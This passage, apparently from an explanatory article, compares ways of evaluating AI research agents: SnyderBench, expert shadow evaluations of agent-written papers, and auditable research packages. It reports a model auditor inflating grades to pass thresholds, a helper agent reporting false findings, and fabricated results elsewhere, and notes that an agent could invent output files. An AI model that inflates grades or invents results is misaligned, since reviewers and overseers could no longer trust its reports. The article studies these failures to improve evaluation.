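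SnyderBench does something similar for political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. PhD candidates and AI graders then made blind comparisons between the proposals and condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. They judged separately which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach them more about something important.

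GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, while almost all the frontier models released in 2026 beat Snyder's more often than not. Their questions mostly did worse, but the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so there may be no stable standard for a model to meet. SnyderBench's scores also depend partly on AI graders, so it relies on model judges more than TasteVal does.

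### Experts review an agent on their own question

Researchers who have spent months on a problem can better judge an answer to it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study led from Princeton University, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question from a paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's work. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers already know where the difficulties are.

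The method replaces anonymous peer review, which others have used to test AI-written papers. Peer review is unreliable even for human work. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, once had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

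The study used the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables relies on. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its running costs and separate credits for graphics processors. It worked in OpenClaw, general-purpose agent software.

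The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems themselves, and their literature searches impressed the reviewers. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data and experiments, the conclusions and the writing.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the logs to find out what had gone wrong. The agents began with ideas similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up too soon. On personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On tables, it tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that a detector based on the model's internal workings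 offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

Neither agent started over, although both had time to do so and finished with more than half their budget for model use unspent. They repeated individual experiments and added checks, but kept their overall approach.

Criticism did not make the agents change direction either. A separate model reviewed the drafts without seeing how the agents had produced them. It never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, and it raised many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to another AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

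In these reviews, the model judges noticed important problems but usually called the papers weak rejections, while the experts considered them clear rejections. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the judges recognized bad work or would have rejected good work too.

The logs also showed good work by the agents that was not visible in their papers. Five times, a helper agent reported something false, and the main agent caught it each time. The team found no invented or misrepresented experiments in the final papers, in contrast to the fabricated results found in ResearchArena.

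Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues add that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the study and read the logs. They released the reviews so others could check their conclusions. The set-up may also have encouraged negative results, because the agent had to hand in a paper and could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing.

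Newer models also outperform the ones in the study. The team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in different agent software and saw most of the same faults, although that agent found a suitable real dataset. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5's multiplier is nearly three times that of Opus 4.8, so current models are probably better at choosing experiments. But models taking TasteVal can see whether each attempt improved the score. The shadow evaluations tested whether an agent could recognize a dead end without that feedback, and TasteVal doesn't measure how much newer models have improved at this.

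Repeating the study would require new unpublished papers and authors willing to review the results. A question also becomes much less useful once the original paper is public, as the personas paper already is, because later agents can find the answer.

### Submissions that software can partly check

Artefact-aware review, in which the grader sees the code and logs, catches faults that a paper hides, but the grader still has to find the relevant files. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, propose a standard package that links them in advance. An Agent-Native Research Artifact has four parts:

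- the claims, the reasoning and the experiments meant to test them
- the code and its settings
- a history of what the researchers tried, including failures
- the raw outputs.

Each claim comes with the experiment that supports it and a result that would refute it. The history is a branching record that includes the hypothesis behind each failed attempt, how it failed and the lesson learned. In the earlier made-up run with the image classifier, the inflated gain would link to the results file that contradicts it, and the poor result on night-time pictures would stay in the history.

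Papers usually leave out failed runs and many of the details needed to replicate the work. Liu and colleagues analysed 24,008 agent runs on a set of machine learning tasks and found that failed runs accounted for 90% of the cost. They also found that the original papers fully specified only 45% of PaperBench's requirements.

The package then goes through checks at three levels. Software confirms in seconds that every required field is present and every link works. A model auditor takes minutes to judge whether the evidence supports the claims, scoring six qualities from 1 to 5. A coding agent takes hours or days to run small versions of the main experiments and see whether the results point in the claimed direction. The agent can't copy the reported numbers because it can't see them.

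To test the auditor, the researchers planted five errors in each of 23 packages. The auditor found 95 of the 115.

| Planted error | Found by the auditor | Could software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A claim cites an experiment that doesn't exist | 23 of 23 | Yes |
| A claim has no result that would refute it | 21 of 23 | Yes |
| An experiment is linked to a claim that doesn't exist | 5 of 23 | Yes |
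| A narrow result becomes a universal claim | 23 of 23 | No |
| A claim recommends an approach recorded as a failure | 23 of 23 | No |

All 20 misses were missing fields or broken links, which software can find with certainty. Liu and colleagues recommend moving the check in the third row to software, and their rules for the first level already cover the checks in the first two rows. The perfect detection rates in the last two rows are encouraging, but the planted errors were fairly blatant, and the rates don't show how often the auditor objected to a sound claim.

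The auditor's grades were less reliable than its list of faults. In 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded its average up just enough to pass the threshold for acceptance. In 22 packages, it correctly identified recommending a failed approach as a critical fault, but didn't lower the relevant score as far as its instructions required. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model should list the faults and software should calculate the grade from them. This would prevent the rounding, although the grade would still depend on which faults the model noticed.

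Rerunning the experiments doesn't settle every claim either. In a test on 15 published papers, an agent working from these packages had a weighted success rate of 64%, compared with 57% for an agent given the paper and its code. Another model judged the results. The packages also included information from PaperBench's expert rubrics, so the new format may not explain the whole gain. At a 64% success rate, a failed attempt is weak evidence against a paper, because the agent may have failed to reproduce a correct result.

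The package could take researchers little effort to produce if software builds it while they work. Liu and colleagues' version reads the conversation between researcher and agent after each session and files the decisions, results and failures. But a language model does the filing, and it may leave out a failure before any grader sees the record. For older papers, a converter can organize the published material but can't recover what was omitted. A link proves only that a file exists. An agent that invented a result could also invent the output file, and the current system lacks the safeguards needed against deliberate deception.

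The table compares the four approaches by the parts of research they can grade.

| Approach | Cost | Retrieval | Synthesis | Rigour | What still depends on a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with tools (DREAM) | Many searches and model calls for each question and report | Checks facts and citations, not how the agent searched | Checks the reasoning against outside evidence | Finds only what the report and outside sources reveal | Nearly every decision |
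| Measured results (TasteVal) | $282 for a run by Opus 5.5, after about $219,000 for the expert baseline | Not graded | Not graded | Measures the choice of experiments, not the care taken with claims | Policing the rules, but not the score |
| Expert review (shadow evaluations) | Up to $3,000 of model use per run, computing time, expert reviews and over 100 hours of log reading | Covered if the reviewers know the literature | Covered | Covered when people also read the logs | The whole verdict, which comes from a few people who are not blinded |
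| Richer submissions (Agent-Native Research Artifacts) | Seconds for links, minutes for the auditor, hours or days to run experiments again | Cannot reveal a source that the agent never found | Compares claims with the evidence in the package | Covers links, failed attempts and some repeated experiments | Whether the evidence supports a claim, and whether a repeated experiment succeeded |
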